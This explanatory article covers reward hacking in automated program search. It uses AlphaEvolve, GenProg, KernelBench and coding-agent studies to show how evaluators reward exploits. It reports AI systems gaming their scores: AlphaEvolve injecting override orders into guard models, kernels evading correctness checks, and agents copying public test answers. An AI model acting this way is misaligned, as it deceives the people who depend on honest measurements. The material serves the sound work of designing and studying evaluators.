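# Optimising against an automated evaluator: how staged evaluation, multi-seed scoring and hill-climbing can reward the wrong solutions

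## How automated search uses a scoring program

In automated program search, a computer writes many possible solutions to a problem, runs each one, and keeps those that get the highest scores from a scoring program. Each possible solution is called a *candidate* and is usually a short program. The scoring program is called the *evaluator*. It is also called the fitness function in an evolutionary search, which breeds new candidates from old ones. The part that generates candidates is the *proposer*, today usually a large language model. Companies use these searches to speed up software, plan deliveries and design chips, and mathematicians use them to look for record-breaking constructions.

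The search selects candidates only by their score, so it keeps one that scores higher whether it is a better solution, exploits a flaw in the evaluator or a quirk of the test cases, or benefits from a lucky random draw.

### One turn of the loop

The standard example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its predecessor, FunSearch, as a language model paired with an evaluator that guards against the model's confabulations. FunSearch evolved one short function at a time and needed about a million samples from its model, whereas AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files and needs only thousands.

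A job scheduler is a convenient running example because AlphaEvolve's developers evolved a real one. A scheduler decides which machine in a data centre gets which job. Poor placements can leave resources unusable, such as when a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle. The search tries to improve one small function, which takes the processor capacity and memory that a job needs and that a machine has free, and returns a number. The scheduler gives the job to the machine with the highest number.

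The user supplies a *starting program* (Google's product pages call it the seed program) and an evaluator. The starting program can be as simple as a function that always returns the same constant. Suppose the evaluator replays three recorded workloads in a simulator (an ordinary Tuesday, a weekend and a month-end rush) and returns the average percentage of the data centre's capacity that does useful work. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the commercial service provides the language models, the database of programs and the software that writes the prompts, while the customer provides the evaluator.

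Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the loop that follows:

1. The controlling program draws a parent from the database of earlier candidates, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement. The model usually replies with an edit, which consists of a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
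3. The controlling program applies the edit, and the evaluator runs the resulting candidate on the three workloads.
4. The candidate enters the database with its score attached.
5. The next turn starts with a fresh draw of parents. Better programs get more use, but the database also preserves variety, so that the search does not pour all its effort into one family of designs.

*Hill-climbing* is a simpler procedure that doesn't use a database. It keeps the best-scoring program so far, the *incumbent*, makes a small change to it, and keeps the change if the score rises. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlphaEvolve this way, as local search applied to programs that produce mathematical objects rather than to the objects themselves. When full scoring takes a lot of computation, AlphaEvolve can use an *evaluation cascade*,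 a series of increasingly computation-heavy tests in which only candidates that pass one stage reach the next.

The search is random, and the scoring can be too. A *run* is one complete search. Two runs from the same starting program end with different winners because a language model gives different replies to the same prompt. In scoring, if the simulator draws the length of each job at random, the same scheduler will do better on some draws than on others. The number that fixes those draws is the *seed*. Some papers also call independent runs "seeds".

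### The four parts of a score

Users want a scheduler that performs well on every workload the data centre will meet. How well it does so is its *true value*, V. The evaluator returns a different number, S, and the difference has three parts:

S = V + L + G + e

*Evaluator error*, L, comes from a flaw in the scoring rule or code, and repeated testing doesn't remove it. *Test-case error*, G, comes from the choice of the three workloads and changes with a different set. *Noise*, e, changes with the seed, even when the candidate and workloads stay the same.

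The score S can be split exactly into V + L + G + e. If one scheduler were scored on every workload that matters under every possible seed, L would be the average of all those scores minus V. G is the average over all seeds on just the three chosen workloads, minus the average over all workloads and seeds. The last term, e, is the one score the evaluator returned, S, minus the three-workload average. Both averages cancel when the four terms are added, which leaves S.

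This groups errors by what would eliminate them. For example, if a scheduler's code lists the ideal placement for each job in the three test workloads, its advantage belongs under G because new workloads would eliminate it, even though the code looks like a cheat on the evaluator.

An *exploit* is a candidate that scores highly because of an error in the evaluator, without doing the task. Suppose the simulator credits a job as soon as the scheduler places it and never checks whether the machine has enough memory. A scheduler that piles jobs onto full machines would earn nearly full marks, but the jobs would crash in a real data centre. *Reward hacking* is when a system optimised for a score produces exploits. It doesn't require intention, because a random edit that overfills machines gets the same high score as a deliberate one.

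Four invented schedulers show what the search has to work with:

| Candidate | V | L | G | e | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: packs jobs well everywhere | 74 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 72 |
| B: happens to suit the three workloads | 71 | 0 | +4 | 0 | 75 |
| C: had a lucky draw of job lengths | 72 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 74 |
| D: overfills machines | 40 | +50 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The search has access only to the last column, which ranks D first and A last, the reverse of their order by true value.

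### Why the top score overstates

The table is contrived, but the tendency it shows is general. A candidate can reach the top through a high V or through a high L, G or e, and the top candidate usually has some of each. Economists found the same problem in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which the mean winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. According to the same review, bidders made some profit when only three or four competed but lost money when there were six or seven. With more bidders, there is a greater chance that someone's estimate is far too high. In a program search, where candidates take the place of bidders, the *winner's curse* is the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to overstate that candidate's true value.

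How much the winner's score overstates its true value depends on how widely each part of the score varies. If the four parts vary independently from candidate to candidate, and each follows a bell curve, then each part contributes to the winner's lead over the average candidate, on average, in proportion to its variance. If true value accounts for half the variance in S and scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten candidates will score about 4.6 points above the average, and 2.3 of those points will be error. With a thousand candidates, the lead grows to about 9.7 points and the error to 4.9, so searching a hundred times as many candidates roughly doubles the overstatement.

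The extra search has also doubled the true gain, so it was still worthwhile in this mild case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyses the same case for reward models, which are neural networks that score the output of other networks. If the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score also raises the true reward, but by less than the proxy score rises. In the paper's experiments, the stand-in for true reward did not keep rising with the proxy score, so there must have been some other kind of error.

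The most likely cause of harm is scoring error with a long tail, where most candidates have almost no error and a few have an enormous amount. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the damage depends on the extremes of the gap between the measure and the goal. If the gap is normally distributed, harder selection weakens the correlation between measure and goal only slowly, but if it follows a power law, the correlation can turn negative and further selection does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that optimisation stays useful when true value has a longer tail than the error.

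Exploits such as scheduler D produce this kind of tail in L. If one candidate in two hundred overfills machines, a search of ten candidates has about a 5% chance of finding one, and a search of a thousand has a more than 99% chance. If the larger search finds one, it will return a scheduler with a true value of 40, whereas the smaller search would probably have returned one with a true value in the seventies.

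Real searches also build on their own results, which the arithmetic for independent candidates does not account for. A child program inherits most of its parent's code. If that code gained points through a flaw in the simulator or a good fit to the month-end rush, the child usually gains them too, and later edits can add more points in the same way.

Averaging over four independent seeds halves the typical size of the noise e, and averaging over a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* advises customers to make scoring deterministic, so that the same candidate always gets the same score. Fixing the seed does this and gives the search a steady signal, but the score still includes the random error from that seed. That error now behaves like test-case error and disappears only when someone changes the seed.

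Scoring candidates on more workloads reduces G, provided those workloads resemble the ones the chosen candidate will later handle. New workloads matter most after a long search, because the surviving candidates were selected partly for their scores on the old ones. A *held-out test* is useful for this reason, since it uses only cases or seeds that played no part in generating or choosing candidates.

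Neither remedy changes L. Scoring scheduler D on a thousand new workloads with a hundred seeds each would give a very precise estimate of 90. D would also pass a held-out test that uses the same simulator. Fixing the problem requires repairing the evaluator, in this case by making it check memory.

### What automatic scoring buys

Searchers accept these difficulties because language models write plausible code that does not work, and running the code exposes much of it immediately. An edit that crashes the scheduler or leaves half the machines idle gets a low score and is dropped, however persuasive the model's explanation. The search also uses the scores to decide what to try next. When Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and sphere packing.

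*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks while speeding up the training of a machine-learning model. That is almost 300 a day, far more than a team of engineers could review carefully. On one easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues beat the best published bound with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model. Google Cloud tells customers that AlphaEvolve cannot search for solutions to a problem if a person must judge each one.

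The results that have held up best are those that outsiders can check without trusting the score. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the schoolbook method's eight. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The evaluator rounded the coefficients of each proposed method to whole or half numbers, so a method either reproduces the matrix product exactly or fails. For such a finished result, L, G and e are all zero, because the identity holds for every pair of matrices and anyone can verify it.

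Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the method had much practical value, because one complex multiplication takes three real ones and most applications use real matrices. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed that objection by giving a version without complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, have since cut the number of additions and other fast operations accompanying the 48 multiplications from 315 to 204.

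AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement in eleven dimensions of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later record of 604, which other AI agents reached by building on one another's solutions. Davis fairly complained that the first announcement of AlphaEvolve listed the mathematical problems where it set a record but left out the larger number where it did not. Georgiev and colleagues later published results for 67 problems, including failures.

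The real scheduler is a harder case, because no proof can show that a scheduler is good. Google's evaluator was a simulator fed with historical snapshots of its data centres, so all three errors were possible. Two precautions limited them. The evolved function only ranks machines that Google's existing software has already found able to run the job, which rules out the trick of scheduler D. Novikov and colleagues also checked G by testing the winning function on recent workloads that the search had not used, before Google deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements after deployment did not depend on the simulator, so they also checked L. They agreed with its results, showing that the function recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded.

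## Fitness functions that score the wrong thing

Most searches have no filter like the one that kept Google's scheduler from overfilling machines, so whoever writes the evaluator must think of every way to score well without doing the task, ideally before the search starts. People tend to make the same few mistakes: they leave out a check, set a tolerance too wide, count a crash as a pass, weight a sum badly, set a penalty too low, or stop the timer too early.

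### A missing check

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three search programs, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, on problems that researchers often use for such comparisons. In one problem, a candidate decides the order in which a computer system processes transactions. The order matters because transactions that need the same data can hold each other up. The evaluator supplies three workloads of 100 transactions each, works out the *makespan*, which is the time it takes to get through them, and returns

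score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

A makespan of 227, for instance, gives a score of 4,386.

The evaluator also checks whether the candidate's sequence is a permutation of the transactions it contains. This catches duplicate transactions, but the check never compares the sequence with the full workload, so even a sequence of one transaction passes. A candidate can therefore shorten the makespan by leaving transactions out.

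Each search program made forty runs of 200 iterations. These were the best candidates:

| Search program | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's winner schedules one transaction from each workload and skips the other 99. Its score is almost five times that of the best complete schedule, a gap suspicious enough to make someone read the code. OpenEvolve's winner completes two workloads and drops about 45 transactions from the third. Its omissions are harder to notice because its score is only 13% above EvoX's, which could easily pass for a real improvement.

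Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs ended in the extreme exploit. A researcher who made a single run, as many do, would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and one who made three runs would have had about a 15% chance. The two runs also raised AdaEvolve's average. If both scored about 21,000 points, the other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900, below the averages of 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. With the two exploits included, AdaEvolve's average is 4,766, which makes it look like the best choice even for someone who plans only one run.

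The fix is a coverage check that rejects any sequence missing one or more of the 100 transactions. Oved and colleagues kept the official evaluator to compare their results with earlier work. That evaluator would not have rejected partial schedules in the earlier work either.

Evolutionary programs exploited the same kind of omission before language models wrote code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs, robots and designs by mutation and selection. One account describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's "repair" made the program always return an empty list, which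 passed because it had nothing out of order. Like the transaction evaluator, the tests checked how the output was arranged but not whether it was complete.

### Tolerances and sample points

A computer usually stores a real number to about sixteen significant digits, and rounding can make two distances that should be equal differ in the last few digits. An evaluator that required exact equality would reject correct answers, so the programmer allows a small difference. The search can then find incorrect candidates whose errors are smaller than the allowed difference.

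Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical experiments, where AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up of a problem instead of solving it. One problem called for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve produced polygons with many of the corners in almost the same spot, so the differences between the distances were too small for the evaluator to detect.

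Suppose a polygon's twelve corners lie on a circle in three clusters of four, each cluster a billionth of the radius across. From any corner, the distances to the four corners of another cluster differ by at most a billionth of the radius. An evaluator that tolerates ten times that difference treats the four distances as equal, so every corner passes. Tightening the tolerance does not help much, because the search can shrink the clusters. Exact arithmetic helps because it represents coordinates as fractions or algebraic expressions, which lets the evaluator check whether two distances are equal without a tolerance.

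Conditions that must hold everywhere cause a related problem, because a program can test them directly at only finitely many points. Georgiev and colleagues give positivity as an example. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it equals zero at all 101 points, but it is negative everywhere between them. A grid twice as fine would detect the negative values, but −sin²(200πx) would pass that test in the same way.

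A sound test must also cover the gaps between the points. Suppose the evaluator can prove that the function never rises or falls more steeply than some slope K. On a grid with spacing h, every point lies within h/2 of a tested one, so the function cannot fall more than Kh/2 below the nearest tested value. If every tested value is at least Kh/2, the function is never negative. However, this test rejects some valid functions, including most of those that touch zero.

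The team was similarly cautious with the moving sofa problem, which involves finding the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A candidate describes the sofa's movement as a finite list of positions, so the sofa could cut through a wall between two of them. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the movement. Under that rule, AlphaEvolve rediscovered Gerver's sofa, the optimal shape.

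Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists floating-point edge cases among the risks for customers. It recommends fixing the random seeds and testing winners on held-out data. These checks would expose a candidate that had obtained the test answers, but they could easily miss a rounding flaw, because the same faulty code would score the held-out data.

### Failures that earn full marks

Developers may never have tested what an evaluator returns when something goes wrong. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how far a candidate's output differed from the ideal output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the evaluator returned a perfect score for that candidate and for all its peers,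 even those with no exploit in their own code, because they all shared the same files.

In 1997 Robert Feldt, another contributor to the collection, used evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A physics simulator calculated the forces, and candidates scored better if they put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but candidates with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the force was too large a number for the computer to store, so it rolled over to zero, which the evaluator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

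The fix in both cases is to make failure the worst outcome. If a file is missing, a number overflows or a process crashes, the evaluator should return the lowest score or none at all.

Neither search used a language model or had any information about the purpose of its tests. Each varied its candidates blindly and kept the ones that scored well. Lehman and colleagues note that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended solution. For example, the sorting program needed less code to return an empty list than to sort. They think mismatches between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected are probably the most common surprise in digital evolution. Their frequency can't be estimated from the collection, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submitted stories.

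### An easy term and a cheap penalty

Sometimes each measurement is correct but the evaluator combines them badly. Google Cloud describes a score of the form w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃, where AlphaEvolve may raise S₂ and neglect the other two terms.

Suppose a data centre's managers care equally about the percentage of capacity in use, U, and the percentage of urgent jobs that start on time, P. True value is then V = (U + P)/2. The scheduler must also make at least 50 decisions per millisecond, but more speed than that brings no benefit. The evaluator returns S = 0.4U + 0.4P + 0.2R, where R is the number of decisions per millisecond. Three invented schedulers, all fast enough, score as follows:

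| Scheduler | U | P | R | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: compares every machine | 75 | 90 | 50 | 82.5 | 76 |
| F: compares a few machines | 70 | 80 | 120 | 75 | 84 |
| G: takes the first machine on the list | 45 | 50 | 400 | 47.5 | 118 |

The scheduler with the lowest true value ranks first. Unlike U and P, R is easy to raise and can exceed 100.

Google Cloud recommends lowering the weight of the dominant term and says that finding the right weight may take two or three trial runs. In this example, G still leads when the weight is halved to 0.1, with 78 points to F's 72 and E's 71. At 0.05, E leads with 68.5, but a scheduler that made 1,000 decisions per millisecond and matched G on everything else would score 88. Capping the speed term is more reliable. If speed above 50 earns no points, the original weights give E 76 points, F 70 and G 48, and extra speed can't change the order.

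An evaluator that subtracts w points for each rule violation still rewards breaking the rule whenever doing so gains more than w points per violation. Suppose payroll jobs must finish by midnight. The evaluator takes the percentage of capacity in use and subtracts 0.2 points for each late payroll job, but the managers would subtract a full point.

| Scheduler | Capacity in use | Late jobs | V | S |
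|---|---|---|---|---|
| H: meets every deadline | 72 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| J: lets a few jobs slip | 76 | 10 | 66 | 74 |
| K: puts payroll last | 84 | 40 | 44 | 76 |

The worst scheduler, K, again scores highest. Compared with H, K gains 12 points of capacity from 40 late jobs, or 0.3 points per job. J gains 4 points from 10 late jobs, or 0.4 per job. A penalty of 0.35 points per late job would rank J first instead of K, and H comes first only if the penalty exceeds 0.4. Someone who sets the penalty in advance doesn't know these rates, and a long search may find a candidate that gains even more per late job.

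Google Cloud advises raising the penalty substantially. If that fails, it suggests adding a line to the problem description saying that solutions which break the rule are invalid whatever their score. That line affects only what the language model proposes, so the evaluator will still rank any candidate that breaks the rule by the old formula. If the evaluator instead rejects every violation outright, nobody has to guess how large the penalty should be.

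### Faulty measurement of speed and correctness

The Japanese company Sakana AI used evolutionary search to speed up *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing them. Sakana took its tasks from KernelBench, a public set of 250. Each task supplies code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the candidate kernel must produce the same output in less time. The evaluator runs both on random inputs, checks that the outputs match, and calculates the speed-up by dividing the PyTorch code's time by the kernel's.

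Lange, Prasad and colleagues reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (February 2025) that their system had matched or beaten PyTorch on 186 of the tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, but some speed-ups were 50 times or more. Sakana AI advertised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch for common operations, according to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The team had already found one exploit, in which kernels reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, and had thrown out the early results that relied on it.

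Outsiders could not confirm the claimed speed-ups. A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the kernels and helped show that some of them used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. By February 24, four days after the report's date, Sakana had apologised to its readers, made the evaluator stricter and promised to revise the results.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which introduces a corrected version of the benchmark, describes an exploit of this kind. The evaluator runs the PyTorch code first, which leaves the correct answer in the processor's memory. A kernel that does no computation, and is therefore extremely fast, then returns a block of memory it has never written to. If that block holds the leftover answer, the outputs match. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) also identifies the order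 of the two runs as a weakness. It shows another kernel that passed even though its parallel threads read one another's results without the necessary safeguard.

An evaluator can also mismeasure how long a kernel takes. A graphics processor works through several queues of instructions, called streams. If the kernel does its work in one stream while the evaluator times another, the clock can stop before the work is finished. Very small tasks cause a different error. The Stanford lab found dozens that took only microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch any kernel could make up most of the measurement and hide the difference between a good kernel and a poor one. The lab therefore enlarged the tasks until each took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

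In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, measured how much the flaws in KernelBench mattered. They ran a newer version of their system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13. When they excluded the nearly 90 tasks they judged to be flawed, the average fell to 1.49.

Some of the lost speed-up came from correct answers. One kernel multiplied a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix 51 times faster than PyTorch. It scaled each row of the ordinary matrix, which is the correct method. The task's PyTorch code was slow because it did not use this shortcut. Another kernel reached a speed-up of 123.6 on a badly designed task, which averages its intermediate results down to a single number and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers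 into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of a single number is always 1, so the kernel correctly wrote out a constant.

Researchers disagree about which of these tasks to discard. The evaluation group METR removed 43 KernelBench tasks for reasons such as output that barely changed with the input. The Stanford lab instead repaired most of the faulty tasks and kept some redundant operations, arguing that people do write such code. A kernel that replaces wasteful code does save its users time, but presenting a 51-fold speed-up as progress in kernel design is misleading when any competent programmer could have got most of it by rewriting the PyTorch code.

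The lab also recommends comparing each result with what the hardware can physically do. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in question, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Any kernel that appears to finish sooner has exploited the evaluator or the clock. This check does not depend on the evaluator's code, but it catches only extreme cases, because a false speed-up of 1.5 times would usually stay within the physical limit.

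To address the problem, Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with varied inputs and starting conditions and times it in several ways. On that benchmark, their best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

### Types of Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart's 1975 law is about statistical patterns that people try to use for control. All the exploits above are examples of it, so the law alone gives little guidance on how to repair an evaluator. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's distinction between four mechanisms behind the law is more useful here.

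*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a measure is imperfectly correlated with a goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Lucky draws and normally distributed errors in program search are also examples. They make the winner's score too high by a fairly predictable amount, and a statistician can correct for them by discounting high scores.

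*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates out of the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Among complete schedules, a shorter makespan means a better schedule. This stops being true once candidates leave transactions out, and no discount estimated from complete schedules would turn 21,277 into a sensible figure. The remedy is a check that keeps candidates within the range where the measure works.

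*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes *causal* Goodhart as a case where the measure and the goal are related, but changing one need not change the other. Deleting the target files raised GenProg's scores without repairing any program. The researchers needed to keep candidates away from the files that determined their scores, which a coverage check would not have done.

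In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent deliberately games the measure. GenProg could not do this because it had no model of its evaluator. A language model may have one, so the same exploit in code it writes could be accidental or deliberate.

### Smooth scores and near misses

Some of these repairs replace a graded score with a strict pass or fail, which can make searching harder. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this when searching for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. The search became faster and more successful when they used a continuous score based on the distances between the cylinders, rather than counting the touching cylinders and giving illegal arrangements a score of minus infinity.

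The continuous score helped because most edits don't create a new contact. Narrowing a gap from a centimetre to a millimetre is progress, but a search that only counts contacts gives it no credit. Strict deadline rules have the same drawback. If the evaluator rejects every schedule with a late payroll job, a schedule with one late job scores no better than one with forty.

But a continuous score can also favour arrangements that fail the requirement. Seven cylinders form 21 pairs. Suppose one arrangement has 20 exact contacts and one gap of half a centimetre, while another has 21 gaps of a hundredth of a centimetre each. If the score is minus the total width of the gaps, the second arrangement scores higher (−0.21 against −0.5), although none of its cylinders touch. There may or may not be a solution close to it. An exact check at the end will reject it if the gaps never close, but by then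 the search may have used most of its budget narrowing them.

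## Language models that work out how they are scored

GenProg found its exploits by altering code at random. A language model has far more information when it proposes edits, because its prompt describes the problem and shows earlier programs with their scores, and its training data included many tests written by programmers. It can therefore write code that suits the evaluator instead of the task, and may do so on its first attempt.

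Some exploits in a model's code are still accidents that selection has kept. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of an n × n grid. For the competition's 2025 × 2025 grid, a simple construction needs 4,048 tiles and the best one needs 2,112. The prompt specified a program that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 2025 (45²). AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all the perfect squares, but the winning program was erratic on other sizes. This can happen without any knowledge of the evaluator, because a program that works only for perfect squares earns the same score as a general one.

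Models sometimes tailor their code to a benchmark without being told to. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with known scoring flaws. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the function that the evaluator measured, and tuned much of the rest to the evaluation set. Graphics kernels that recognise a benchmark's inputs are another example. Code like this rarely shows whether the model meant to game the score or was just optimising what it could measure.

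Sometimes a model writes explicitly in its reasoning or code comments that it is targeting the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues recorded a clear example when they let AlphaEvolve's programs call language models.

### The guard puzzle

They invented a logic puzzle in the style of Raymond Smullyan, because Gemini, the model they were using, seemed to have memorised the answers to several of Smullyan's own. Three guards stand in front of three doors. The angel always tells the truth, the devil always lies, and the gatekeeper tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110. The player doesn't know which guard or prize is where, and may ask two yes/no questions before opening a door.

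Each candidate program had to write its questions in English, choose a guard for each one and pick a door based on the replies. The evaluator played all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes and returned the average winnings. That took 72 replies per candidate, so the researchers used very cheap language models as the guards and explained the rules to them.

AlphaEvolve began with a strategy that earned less than the $70 average from opening a door at random. It soon found a perfect strategy, which is to ask a guard, "Would you say yes if I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A?" If the prize is there, the devil would answer no to the direct question, so the devil must lie about that answer and say yes. The gatekeeper either tells the truth twice or lies twice, and two lies cancel out, so every guard says yes exactly when the $110 is behind Door A. If the guard says no, asking the same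 question about Door B locates the prize.

This strategy guarantees $110, but it averaged only $83 under the evaluator because the cheap models often failed to follow the double question. At least nine of the 36 games must therefore have missed the top prize.

The proposer recognised in its reasoning that the logic was sound and that the guards' handling of the question was holding back the score. It first tried clearer wording, which raised the average to $93 and then $94. Then it proposed to stop playing by the rules of the puzzle and "attack the framework of the simulation itself". In later versions, it asked for a plain fact-check, told the guard to answer as the angel would, and pretended that a system error had occurred. These versions earned $96, $98 and $103. In the last version, it announced that the guard's role was suspended and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which earned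 the full $110.

That program has a perfect score but doesn't solve the puzzle. It asks direct questions with an order attached, and a guard who followed the rules would ignore the order. A player who asked such a guard directly about Door A and then, if the answer was no, about Door B would win about $77 on average.

| Strategy | Guards who follow the rules | Cheap models as guards |
|---|---|---|
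| Double question, first wording | $110 | $83 |
| Direct question with an order to tell the truth | about $77 | $110 |

The evaluator error was therefore −$27 for the correct solution and about +$33 for the exploit, enough to reverse their order. The rewording that came in between is harder to judge. Making the question clearer was a real improvement, but each further step towards outright manipulation also raised the score by a few dollars, so nothing in the score would have stopped the search along the way.

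### The function-guessing game

In the second experiment, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions and earned 1,000 units for each one it got almost exactly right. It could spend 1 unit to see the function's value at a point. It could spend 10 units to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function, or to consult another model that did not know the function and run any code that model wrote. The functions started as straight lines and became extremely complicated. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

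Early programs played as the researchers had intended. They asked the oracle whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, gave the other model the answers and some values of the function, and had it write a search for the exact formula.

The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions, so that a program specialising in one type could not get a high score by luck. Each program therefore needed hundreds of calls to the oracle, and they again had to use a very cheap model. They had instructed the oracle never to reveal the function, but it sometimes repeated the formula in its reply when a program phrased its question in a certain way. For example, its reply to a question about whether a function was periodic began with the statement that this was easy to decide for 1/(x + 6). After that, the best programs differed in how quickly they could get the formula out of the oracle.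 Using many functions had reduced test-case error but increased evaluator error, because it made a better oracle too expensive.

The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" from the oracle and treated any other reply as "yes". This worked better, but the oracle often gave wrong answers about the harder functions, and the second model did not always write good search code. The programs still beat those from a separate search without access to language models, though less reliably than the researchers had hoped.

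Unlike in the guard puzzle, Georgiev and colleagues quote no plan to deceive the oracle. Selection alone could have produced the same result. A question that happened to draw out a formula would have scored well, and later programs would have inherited its wording.

### Exploits by coding agents

Most of the 2026 measurements come from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs over many steps. An agent that keeps revising its code to raise a score is doing something close to hill-climbing.

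In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave agents 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting house prices or finding tumour-like growths in medical images. Each agent's workspace contained training data and a public test set, both with the correct answers. A second, private test set stayed hidden. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds. A run counted as exploitative if the agent used the public test answers as a shortcut at least once, for example by copying them into its predictions or training on them.

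Thirteen agents each made three runs on every task, for a total of 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues count 403 of these as exploitative, or 30.4%, although they give the number as 462 in their conclusion. Every task had at least one exploitative run, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only agent with none. The rate was 61.0% for OpenAI's GPT models and 27.3% for Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-5.4 exploited the answers in 97.1% of its runs. The GPT models mostly copied the answers, while the Claude models more often trained on them.

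The counts are probably too low. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, and in a comparison with human reviewers on 214 rounds it missed 15 exploits and wrongly reported two.

More capable agents exploited more often. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds, and 0.72 after thirty, between the agents' best private scores and their exploitation rates. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The sample was small, with thirteen agents from four model families. The three Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely exploited anything, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between them and the GPT and Claude models.

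The public score was misleading in an earlier trial by the same team. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five attempts to predict an outcome from census data, with 200 public and 200 private cases. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public cases, but accuracy on the private cases stayed near 81%.

### Pressure and instructions

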